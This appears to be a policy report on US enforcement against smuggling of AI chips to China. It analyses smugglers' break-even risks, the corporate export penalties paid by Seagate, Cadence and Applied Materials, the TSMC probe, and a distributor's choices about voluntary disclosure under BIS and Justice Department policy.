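A fine comes on top of forfeiture and can be up to twice the gain, or $10.8 million for a profit of $5.4 million. Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), prosecutors who want a fine that large must generally prove the gain to a jury or get the defendant to admit it. Actual fines have been far smaller, from Gharawi's $5,000 to Zuccarelli's $50,000. Judges have to consider what a defendant can pay, and someone who has forfeited everything and is about to go to prison usually can't pay much.

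### What smugglers earn

Public evidence on resale margins is thin, and some of it describes prices rather than profits. In June 2023, Reuters found vendors in Shenzhen selling A100s for about $20,000 each, double the usual price. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that racks of eight B200s were selling in China for about 50 percent more than similar equipment in the United States. Those premiums had to cover freight, bribes and every middleman's share, so no single smuggler would have kept all of them.

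In the Keelung case, the alleged profit was $286,000 per B300 server, a margin of 57 percent if such a server cost $500,000. In the Georgia case, the defendants discussed making millions of dollars in profit on each order, according to the Justice Department. Their first order was for $170 million, so a profit of $5 million, for example, would have been only 3 percent.

Hao Global's margin may also have been small. It passed all of Fortune Global's $1.5 million on to Lenovo, and the known total it received from China roughly matched what it paid for chips. Hsu presumably earned something, perhaps a fee not yet paid, but the large markups may have gone to whoever sold the chips in China.

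The markup also depends on what buyers can get legally. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, which should lower what a careful customer will pay for them. The Wire China suggests that licensed H200 sales could reduce smuggling by giving Chinese companies a legal source. Smugglers would then have more reason to focus on newer chips, such as the B200, that Nvidia still cannot sell in China.

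### When an order stops paying

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that many offenders weigh the likely gain from a crime against the likely punishment. A simple version of his model can be applied to Hsu's first order. Let *G* be the smuggler's profit if nobody catches him, *L* his loss if somebody does, and *p* the chance of getting caught. On average, the order earns

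(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

which falls to zero when *p* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the chance of getting caught is higher than that, smuggling loses money on average.

Suppose the smuggler pays $10.8 million for the 60 baseboards himself and expects to sell them for 50 percent more, so *G* is $5.4 million. If agents seize the boards, he loses the $10.8 million and goes to prison for a year, which he would pay an assumed $1 million to avoid, though people surely differ. *L* is then $11.8 million, and the break-even chance is 5.4 ÷ 17.2, or about 31 percent.

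If the Chinese buyer has paid for the boards in advance and agents seize them, the buyer rather than the front company loses the $10.8 million. The front company loses its expected profit, and its owner goes to prison. In that case *L* covers only the prison term. The table gives the break-even chance of getting caught for both situations, leaving out fines, legal costs and damage to the smuggler's business.

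| Who paid for the boards | Markup | Profit | 1 year in prison | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smuggler | 10% | $1.08 million | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| The smuggler | 50% | $5.4 million | 31% | 27% | 21% |
| The smuggler | 100% | $10.8 million | 48% | 42% | 34% |
| The buyer, in advance | 10% | $1.08 million | 52% | 21% | 10% |
| The buyer, in advance | 50% | $5.4 million | 84% | 57% | 35% |
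| The buyer, in advance | 100% | $10.8 million | 92% | 73% | 52% |

For smugglers who use their own money, losing the hardware matters far more than prison. At a 50 percent markup and with no prison term, they would break even if their chance of being caught were 33 percent. A one-year prison term lowers that break-even chance by only two percentage points, and a ten-year term lowers it by about 13. The length of the sentence matters much more for a front that uses the buyer's money, since prison is nearly all it has to lose.

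The dispute over the definition of proceeds affects how much a smuggler can lose. With the same numbers, a smuggler caught after delivery who forfeits only the $5.4 million profit is in the same position as the front company, except that he also faces prison. If he must forfeit the whole $16.2 million, he also loses the $10.8 million he paid for the boards, as if agents had seized them. With a four-year prison sentence, forfeiting the full amount instead of only the profit lowers the break-even chance from 57 percent to 27 percent. This assumes he has the money, which a shell company like Hao Global may not.

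Larger orders pay better because the sentencing guideline does not depend on order size. A 50 percent markup on Hsu's second order, for $55.6 million, would bring in $27.8 million. If the buyer funds the order and the sentence is four years, the break-even chance rises from 57 percent to 87 percent.

The chance that smugglers get caught is the hardest number to find. The chips in the US cases come to about 7 percent of the median CNAS estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. If the chance of getting caught on an order were 7 percent, smuggling would be profitable in almost every row of the table, except for the smuggler who uses his own money for a 10 percent markup and roughly breaks even at four years. But the lowest CNAS estimate is 10,000 chips. If that were correct, the known cases would cover more than 90 percent of the trade, and smuggling would be very unprofitable at that rate. The share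 of chips in prosecuted cases is also a crude measure of the chance that a given order fails.

If each order carried a 7 percent chance of getting caught, a smuggler would have about a 52 percent chance of getting caught within ten orders. The tenth order would have a lower expected profit than the first only if the court could also take the profits from the earlier ones. Prosecutors can therefore deter smuggling more by tracing old shipments, as they did with at least 20 of ALX's, than by charging only the last one.

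Better enforcement can partly offset its own deterrent effect. If agents seize more shipments, chips become scarcer in China and the markup rises, which attracts people willing to take a bigger risk. But buyers then pay more for fewer chips, so the controls have some effect even if smuggling continues.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Most criminologists think that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found good evidence that the risk of arrest deters crime, but little that making long sentences longer does. Some studies do find that harsher sentences deter. In 2006, Italy released thousands of prisoners on the condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of any new one. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova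 (2009) found that each extra month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1 percent. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that California's "three strikes" law cut felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 percent.

These studies mostly concern street crime, and research closer to chip smuggling offers less support for prison. David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet (1995) compared white-collar offenders who had gone to prison with similar offenders who had not, and found no clear difference in how often they reoffended over about ten years. Their study measured the effect on the people punished, so it provides little evidence about whether the sentences deterred others, which is the main purpose of prosecuting defendants such as Hsu and Sun.

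Several defendants allegedly continued after a warning: Hsu after the Atlanta detention, the Georgia group after its first order failed, and Liaw after reading about arrests for chip smuggling. But this evidence is biased, because court files don't include people who were deterred, such as someone who read about the ALX arrests and decided not to buy GPUs for a customer in Shenzhen.

These prosecutions plausibly deter smuggling. Smuggling servers takes months of planning and a lot of calculation, so smugglers are more likely to weigh the risks than people who commit crimes on impulse. Many also have something to lose besides their freedom. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically, some of them through legitimate trading companies that notice how profitable GPUs are. The owner of such a company has a business, a bank account and perhaps a visa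 at stake. Hsu could lose his citizenship, and Brian Raymond lost a job offer because of his arrest.

Officials publicly emphasize that smugglers will be caught. Covering Katy News reported that Ganjei promised to "find each and every person or business" that illegally exports the technology. He can't do that with the investigators he has, and Lennart Heim told The Wire China that reducing smuggling to zero would not be "cost effective". The failed $170 million order in Georgia suggests that making suppliers check their customers more carefully is a cheaper way to raise the risk for smugglers.

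## Penalizing companies: the large settlements

Hao Global pleaded guilty but had almost nothing the government could collect. Large companies can pay, and since 2023 three American ones have agreed to the biggest known export penalties in the chip industry, though none of their cases involved GPUs. Seagate sold hard drives to Huawei, Cadence supplied chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, and Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines to China's leading chip manufacturer.

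The settlements also differ from the smuggling cases in that each seller dealt with its customer for years and had plenty of information about who it was. All three customers were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sending a listed organization goods covered by the EAR generally requires a license, even if the goods are otherwise unrestricted.

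### Seagate's drives for Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it extended the license requirement to some goods made outside the United States, even if they contained no American parts. A foreign-made product now needed a license if the seller knew that Huawei was involved in the transaction and if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, was a direct product of certain American technology or software.

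Seagate applied this test only to the last stage of its manufacturing, although the rule covered every stage, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*. Seagate used a laser inspection system based on American technology to find defects in its disks, and etching and coating machines also based on American technology to make the drives' recording heads. BIS considered this equipment essential to the factories, so the drives needed a license.

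Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, without a license. The only other two companies that could make such drives had publicly stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate's chief financial officer told a conference in September 2020 that the company saw no particular restriction on continuing.

Huawei's drive purchases from Seagate rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. Seagate moved supply from an American customer to China and approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei. In January 2021, one of Seagate's equipment suppliers notified it that goods made with the supplier's machines could need a license to be shipped to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping for eight more months, which makes its misreading of the rule harder to excuse.

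BIS charged Seagate with 429 violations, and the company admitted the conduct. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 20 quarterly installments of $15 million, the last due in July 2028. Thirteen installments, totaling $195 million, had come due by early December 2026. Seagate must also complete three audits of its compliance with the rules on foreign-made goods, the first by an outside consultant and the other two internally. A five-year denial order is suspended as long as the company pays and completes the audits on time.

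Seagate's $300 million penalty was roughly 14 percent of the maximum, which would have been about $2.2 billion, or twice the value of the sales. The order does not show how the penalty was calculated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes the penalty as more than twice the agency's estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales. The estimated profit was therefore below $150 million, or less than 14 percent of the price of the drives.

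### Cadence's customer in Changsha

Cadence, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips, and ready-made parts of chip designs. One of its customers was the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, the same military institution where investigators found a Sun Microsystems server in the 1990s. BIS added the university to the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work.

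Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the name Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* notes that the subsidiary's customer database gave the center's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but the university's campus has a 54 Deya Road. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive." The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that the company admitted employees also installed Cadence hardware on the campus.

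Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, after a change in the regulations led them to check customers more thoroughly, and they stopped the sales. But Cadence then agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with the center, and passed on software and designs that Cadence had already exported illegally.

BIS and the Justice Department used different legal theories for much the same conduct. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was in 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million. It added two violations for the dealings with Phytium and three because companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, could still download Cadence's software. The Justice Department charged conspiracy under section 371, which required proof of willfulness. Cadence accepted that element in its plea agreement.

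The Phytium charges could matter to server makers because they rest on a rule against selling, servicing or otherwise dealing in goods that a company knows have already been involved in an export violation. A manufacturer that repaired a server in Shenzhen, knowing it had been smuggled there, could violate this rule even if it had played no part in the smuggling.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence and the prosecutors agreed that the gain from the crime was $45.3 million, which made the maximum fine $90.6 million. A 20 percent reduction for cooperation and improvements to its compliance program brought the fine to $72.5 million. Cadence also agreed to forfeit $45.3 million. BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95.3 million but suspended half of it pending payment of the criminal fine, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Justice Department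 credited $24.8 million of Cadence's payment to BIS against the fine.

| Component | Amount imposed | Amount payable after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $47.7 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million | $45.3 million |
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million |
| Total | $213.1 million | $140.6 million |

After the credits, the criminal fine and the civil penalty total $95.3 million, the same as the civil penalty alone. The fine therefore changed only which department got the money. The criminal case added the forfeiture, a felony plea and three years of probation.

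The agreed gain includes the full price of what Cadence sold and the market value of the hardware it lent, with no deduction for costs. Prosecutors would want to calculate a smuggler's proceeds the same way. But Cadence accepted this figure in a negotiation, and a court might calculate proceeds differently in a contested case.

During probation, Cadence must report to prosecutors every year on its compliance program, and at the end a senior executive must certify that the company has met its obligations. According to DLA Piper, BIS also required two audits covering the period through 2028. The plea agreement bars Cadence from deducting the criminal penalties from its taxes or having an insurer reimburse them.

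The plea needed a judge's approval. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), updated that September, still described the company as having agreed to plead guilty. It is unclear whether a judge has since sentenced the company.

### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It built much of this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and its customers included SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. On September 25, 2020, BIS notified Applied that it needed a license to send SMIC such equipment. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

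Applied had been preparing for restrictions since the spring. Under what it called a "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester began building equipment ordered by SMIC, then shipped it to South Korea with the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested it, then sent it to China. The day after the letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a manager told employees they needed to go into "hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

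Applied's trade specialists believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. They used a checklist that weighted labor hours heavily, and when a machine passed, staff overrode the company's automatic block on shipments to SMIC. Substantial transformation is a customs law test that the EAR do not use.

BIS concluded that the equipment had remained American throughout, since production began in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. Some modules sat in storage in Korea unchanged. Foreign-made goods can fall outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than a certain share of their value, usually 25 percent. BIS decided that this exception did not apply because the work in Korea had not produced a foreign-made item.

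The order calls all this a misunderstanding, but the company had a strong reason to prefer its own interpretation, because it expected to lose $112 million to $150 million in annual revenue if SMIC bought ion implanters elsewhere. Applied was also requesting licenses to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Gloucester, so it was already in regular contact with the agency and could have asked whether the Korean route was legal.

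BIS charged Applied with 54 illegal re-exports and two attempted ones, covering equipment worth $126,250,150. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice that amount and the most the law allowed. It had 30 days to pay the full amount, without installments. It must also conduct two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027. BIS suspended a three-year denial order on conditions like Seagate's.

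The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Applied said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action, Azernews reported. Prosecutors may have dropped the case because a sincere misreading of the rules would be a strong defense to a criminal charge that requires willfulness.

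### Penalties compared with sales and revenue

The penalties in the table are the amounts each company has to pay after credits. Revenue is for the last full year in which most of the violations took place, and comes from Applied's BIS order and the other companies' annual reports. The table also includes Bosch, a German company that agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million in sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026). Bosch avoided prosecution under a Justice Department policy that rewards companies for disclosing violations and cooperating.

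| Company | Unlawful sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Penalty as share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% | 2.8% (fiscal 2021) |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 310% | 5.2% (2020) |
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% | 1.0% (fiscal 2022) |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | Less than 0.1% (2024) |

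Cadence has the highest ratio partly because it is the only company in the table that also faced criminal penalties. BIS's penalty alone was 210 percent of the value of the 56 sales and loans, close to Applied's ratio.

Seagate's penalty was by far the smallest relative to the sales involved. The company sold almost nine times as much as Applied and misread a rule in a similar way. At Applied's ratio of penalty to sales, it would have owed $2.2 billion, about a fifth of a year's revenue. Seagate's business was weak in 2023, which may explain the installments and perhaps part of why the penalty was relatively small. BIS may also have become stricter, since the Seagate settlement dates from the Biden administration and the Cadence and Applied settlements from the Trump administration. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

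BIS called Applied's penalty the second-highest it had ever imposed. That ranking must leave out ZTE, which agreed in 2018 to pay BIS $1 billion for breaking its earlier settlement.

### The TSMC investigation

The case closest to AI chips involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. In late 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. It matched one TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reported.

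That April, two unnamed sources said that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation, according to The Japan Times (2025). No settlement, penalty or formal end to the investigation has been made public, so the case may still be open.

If the maximum is twice the value of the sales, a $1 billion penalty would require about $500 million in unlawful transactions. The penalty would be a little over 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion, a share of revenue similar to Applied's.

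The TSMC case would be harder to prove than Seagate's. Seagate had signed contracts with Huawei, so it clearly knew who the customer was. TSMC's customer was Sophgo, so if BIS relied on the Huawei rule, it would have to show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved or ignored signs that made this highly probable. BIS could model that argument on the Cadence settlement, but Cadence's employees had visited the real customer's campus.

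### Sellers of GPUs and servers

Nvidia, Super Micro and Lenovo appear in the smuggling cases as suppliers, but it is unclear whether BIS is pursuing a civil case against any of them. In their November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice disclosed that investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The statement mentions no penalty against Nvidia. It counts 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations, which fits the 16 people in the known cases plus Hao Global.

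Civil cases may simply take longer. BIS penalized Seagate about a year and a half after its last unlawful sale, but the Cadence and Applied settlements took more than three and a half years. At that pace, penalties for sales that ended in May 2025 would come between late 2026 and 2029.

A seller's legal exposure also depends on its place in the supply chain. Lenovo's sales to Hao Global were domestic, so BIS would have to show that Lenovo knew, or had reason to know, that the GPUs were going abroad illegally. Investigators could cite the vacant office, as they cited the nonexistent street address in the Cadence case, but Cadence's staff had far more information about their customer. Nvidia is another step removed when it sells to a server maker that then sells to someone else.

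Super Micro is more exposed because it shipped the servers out of the United States. If prosecutors are right that at least $510 million worth reached China illegally, a penalty of twice that value would be at least $1.02 billion, more than Seagate, Cadence and Applied together have agreed to pay. Super Micro has about $22 billion in annual revenue from which to pay it. The company's defense that insiders deceived it would not necessarily prevent a civil penalty, but could persuade BIS to accept a smaller one.

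The joint statement also claims that export penalties are eighteen times higher than under the Biden administration. The comparison is probably with a single year of low penalties, such as 2024, when the Commerce Department counted only $16 million. It cannot be between the two administrations' totals, because Seagate's penalty under Biden was $300 million by itself, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion.

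### When a penalty becomes a cost of business

Critics of corporate settlements argue that a company can treat the penalty as one more expense. Judged by their revenue, all of these companies could afford their penalties. But a company deciding whether to make a particular sale would compare the penalty with the profit on that sale and consider how likely it was to get caught.

Unlike a smuggler whose goods are seized, these companies had already delivered their goods and been paid. A seller in that position earns the profit whether or not it is caught, and pays the penalty only if it is. An illegal sale therefore breaks even when the chance of paying the penalty equals the profit divided by the penalty. Seagate's penalty was a little more than twice its profit, so its break-even chance is just under 50 percent. Cadence's would be 32 percent if all its revenue from the sales had been profit.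 At Applied's fiscal 2022 gross margin of about 47 percent, a penalty of twice the sales gives a break-even chance of about 23 percent.

Seagate and Applied probably faced a higher chance of getting caught than that, because they sold openly to famous companies and kept full records. Seagate had even announced its position at a conference. A penalty of twice the sales is probably enough to make such open violations unprofitable. It is less adequate when a supplier sells through a front company and can plausibly deny knowing the real buyer, because a penalty is then much less likely.

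Because the statutory maximum is based on sales, it also does the least to deter sellers of the most profitable products, including GPUs. A seller with a 10 percent margin breaks even at a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75 percent, which would raise the break-even chance to about 37 percent.

These calculations leave out a customer's future business. Applied estimated that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year. If the Korean shipments helped it keep SMIC, the $252.5 million penalty was about a quarter of one year's benefit, though Applied could have kept some of the business legally through licensed sales.

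Settlements bring the government money and information that trials may not. The New Jersey warehouse investigation led to the seizure of about $30 million in equipment, while Applied had to pay more than eight times that within a month of settling. Companies also admit what they did, often in enough detail for competitors to learn from it. Seagate's order, for example, shows drive and chip manufacturers that they must check the equipment used at every stage of production.

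Speed is a weaker argument for settling. Cadence's lawyers froze the university's account in September 2020, and the settlement came almost five years later. Some legal questions also remain open because no judge tested BIS's interpretation. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues that the Applied settlement leaves significant questions about how to treat goods assembled abroad with American components. A manufacturer that does more of its work in Korea, or buys more parts there, still has to guess how BIS would treat its goods.

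The audits are useful but limited. Applied will conduct its own audits, as Seagate does for two of its three. Super Micro's 2024 internal review missed the alleged diversion scheme. An outside auditor could also miss a well-made false lease, but would have less reason to overlook problems with a profitable customer.

Individuals have mostly avoided punishment in these cases. Some of Applied's managers lost their jobs. The Justice Department named no individual defendant when it announced the Cadence plea, even though it described employees who hid the customer's identity and earned commissions on sales. Shareholders, including those who bought shares after the violations ended, pay for a settlement. Prosecuting a manager who deliberately concealed a customer's identity would probably deter other managers more than a larger corporate fine would.

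The suspended denial orders are potentially the harshest part of the Seagate and Applied settlements. BIS activated one against ZTE in April 2018, cutting the company off from American goods because it had made false statements about disciplining employees. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to the $1 billion penalty and accepted outside compliance monitors.

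But the Seagate and Applied orders tie the suspension to paying on time and completing audits, and neither names a new export violation as a trigger. BIS would also find it much harder to shut down Applied, because it is an American company that had about 34,000 employees at the time of the violations, and chipmakers in the United States and allied countries depend on its machines.

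## Deciding whether to disclose a company's own violation

Suppose a California distributor shipped 71 GPU servers worth $20 million to a reseller in Malaysia in the spring of 2026, when that export needed no license. In December, a technician receives a repair request from Shenzhen for a server whose serial number matches one in that shipment. The company has to decide whether to tell the government, which may not already know.

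The distributor may not have violated anything. If the reseller decided to send the servers to China only after they arrived, the illegal re-export was probably the reseller's violation alone, and the distributor can report it to BIS as a tip. If the servers were going to China from the start, the distributor exported them there without a license, and BIS generally doesn't have to prove that the distributor knew. The distributor can't tell which happened from one serial number, but it doesn't need to be certain before reporting, because BIS accepts disclosures from companies that only believe they "may have violated" the rules.

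### The first weeks

The distributor should immediately hold every order for the reseller, along with repairs and spare parts for the 71 servers. The rule that BIS used against Cadence forbids dealing in goods after a known violation. Under *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, a company that has disclosed a violation can ask BIS for permission to resume such dealings. It only has to notify BIS to bring the servers back to the United States. If another shipment is already on its way, the distributor should report it by telephone, because agents may still be able to stop it.

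The company also has to keep people from deleting records, including chats on personal phones. If it discloses, it must keep all relevant documents until BIS asks for them or closes the case. ZTE's nightly deletion of emails contributed to an obstruction charge in its export case. The salesperson who handled the reseller should not control the files or run the review.

BIS wants a company to send a first notice as soon as possible after discovering a violation, before the company has finished investigating. The notice can be a short email that names a contact person and describes the suspected violation. The company then has 180 days from the date BIS receives the notice to submit a full account, with the names of everyone involved, the value and classification of the goods, an explanation of what happened and the supporting documents. BIS can extend the deadline, sometimes on the condition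 that the company gives the agency more time to bring charges. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, since the company gets no credit for violations it leaves out.

Early notice matters because a disclosure does not count if a federal agency has already learned much the same thing from someone else and opened an inquiry. The distributor can't know whether agents are already investigating the reseller. If it spends four months on an internal review before sending the first email, it may lose credit for disclosing, even if it never decided against doing so.

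Senior management must know about the disclosure and authorize it. A compliance officer who went to BIS alone would be giving a tip, and the company would get no credit for it. The authorization requirement could be a problem when a senior executive is a suspect, as Wally Liaw is in the Super Micro case. The board would probably have to make the decision without that executive.

### BIS, the Justice Department or both

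If the review finds only honest mistakes, the distributor can reasonably report to BIS alone. For minor violations, such as an immaterial error in an export declaration, BIS accepts a shorter report and generally responds within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action. A $20 million diversion of GPU servers to China would almost certainly count as a significant violation, so BIS would investigate it.

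If the review finds that a salesperson knew about Shenzhen, reporting only to BIS is risky. BIS can refer a disclosed violation for prosecution. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) notes that a disclosure made only to a regulator generally earns no credit from the Justice Department, though prosecutors can make an exception for one made in good faith. Notifying both agencies on the same day is safer. The Justice Department's notice should go to its National Security Division, which handles export crimes.

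The department's current policy dates from March 10, 2026, and covers all corporate crime except antitrust. It has three tiers, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The company disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem promptly, and there are no aggravating circumstances | A declination, meaning a decision not to prosecute; the company gives up its profits and compensates any victims |
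| It cooperated and fixed the problem but does not qualify for a declination | Usually a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the guideline range |
| Anything else | Prosecutors decide |

According to Davis Polk (2026), a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it reaches the department before prosecutors know about the misconduct and the company has no existing duty to tell them. It must also come before there is an imminent threat of exposure. JD Supra's *One Policy For All* describes a 120-day window for disclosing after an internal whistleblower report. If the distributor's technician reported the Shenzhen request as suspected smuggling, that window may already have opened, and it is shorter than BIS's 180 days.

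The new policy is more generous than the National Security Division's earlier one. Under that policy, a company that met every requirement could expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine, as Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* explains. It can now expect a declination. But some terms are stricter than in the Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, on which the department modeled the new one. The 2025 policy offered a flat 75 percent reduction in the second tier. The new policy also lets prosecutors count similar past misconduct from any period, while the 2025 policy limited them to the previous five years, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

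Aggravating circumstances include the nature and seriousness of the offense, a phrase vague enough to cover almost any large chip diversion. The National Security Division used to list large profits, the involvement of senior managers and the threat to national security as aggravating factors. Covington asks whether the division will keep applying them under the new wording, which may be the most important open question in the policy for a server distributor. Prosecutors can still decline a case with aggravating circumstances if they think the company's disclosure and cooperation outweigh them.

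### A $20 million diversion under the penalty matrix

In a settlement, BIS sets a base civil penalty according to whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious," meaning particularly serious, and then adjusts that amount. Because each server is worth about $281,700, the legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction even if the distributor shipped the servers one at a time. If each transaction counts as one violation, the penalties could total up to $40 million.

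BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, which contains the penalty guidelines, gives these ceilings for the base amount:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Half the transaction value: $10 million | Half the legal maximum: $20 million |
| Not disclosed | The transaction value: $20 million | The legal maximum: $40 million |

A disclosed egregious case has the same penalty ceiling as an undisclosed ordinary one, so the distributor's lawyers would work as hard on whether the case is egregious as on the disclosure. BIS decides that mainly by considering whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much harm the export could do. The potential harm would count against the distributor whatever its employees knew, because BIS considers how sensitive the goods are and how it would have treated a license application. A false certification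 that deceived the sales team would help the distributor on the other two factors. An email telling a customer not to mention China would probably make the case egregious.

The adjustments can raise or lower the base amount, but not above the legal maximum. Cooperation, better compliance and evidence that BIS would have approved a license reduce it. A deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation increases it. Silence can therefore raise the penalty in two ways, because the company loses the 50 percent reduction and also faces an aggravating factor. It is less clear whether silence can also make a case egregious. The guidelines give weight in that decision to "Factor D," labeled "individual characteristics," but Factor D in the current list is the failure to disclose. BIS probably forgot to update the cross-reference when it revised the guidelines in September 2024.

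That revision also removed caps on penalties in non-egregious cases, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). All four amounts are now ceilings, so BIS can set a much lower penalty, which makes the penalty harder to predict.

If the distributor refuses to settle, it risks a larger penalty. BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction in settlements, but in litigation it can add others, such as two false statements in the export declaration for each shipment. Three violations per shipment would raise the theoretical maximum penalty to $120 million.

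### What companies that disclosed have paid

In November 2024, BIS announced a $500,000 penalty against GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer. According to BIS, the company sent 5,697 silicon wafers worth $17.1 million to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese firm on the Entity List, in 74 shipments during 2021 and 2022. SJ Semiconductor packaged and tested chips for one of GlobalFoundries' customers. Because of a data entry error, GlobalFoundries' software didn't flag the firm, Manufacturing Dive reports. The company disclosed the shipments in two submissions in 2023.

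GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of the wafers' value. At that rate, the distributor would owe about $585,000. Other companies that disclosed have paid far more:

| Company | Announced | Transactions | BIS penalty | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | $17.1 million in wafers, to a listed Chinese firm | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | 2024 | $6.67 million in transistors and related products, to Russia | $3.3 million | 49% |
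| Exyte | 2026 | $2.8 million in factory equipment, to SMIC in China | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72.4 million in sensors and software, to Huawei | $36.2 million | 50% |

The Exyte case is the most discouraging for a company considering disclosure. The German company's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver flowmeters and similar parts to SMIC. These were ordinary goods that needed a license only because SMIC was the recipient. Exyte investigated and disclosed the deliveries, but still paid slightly more than half their value. The base amount in an ordinary disclosed case is capped at half the value, so BIS must have either treated the case as egregious or raised the base amount for aggravating factors. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) argues that disclosure probably spared the company something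 worse, such as a denial order.

GlobalFoundries probably did better because its mistake was clerical. Exyte's subsidiary allegedly knew that SMIC was the end user, and Bosch's staff overlooked several warnings from other companies, one of which mentioned Seagate's $300 million penalty. Seagate is not known to have disclosed its sales to Huawei, yet it paid 27 percent of their value, a smaller share than Bosch paid. That comparison weakens BIS's case for disclosure, although the Seagate settlement came before the 2024 guidelines.

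These cases also make disclosure look more likely to end in a penalty than it usually is. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, notes that BIS has resolved nearly all voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action, and that those outcomes seldom become public. But penalties tend to come in cases involving chips, China or listed companies, so the distributor would probably be penalized even if it disclosed.

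### Declinations and one near miss

Bosch also received the National Security Division's first declination under the new policy. Bosch gave up its $11.4 million profit, but the two agencies credited each other's penalties, so the total stayed at about $36.2 million. If the distributor had earned 10 percent on its $20 million sale and received the same treatment, giving up the $2 million profit would not add to its BIS penalty.

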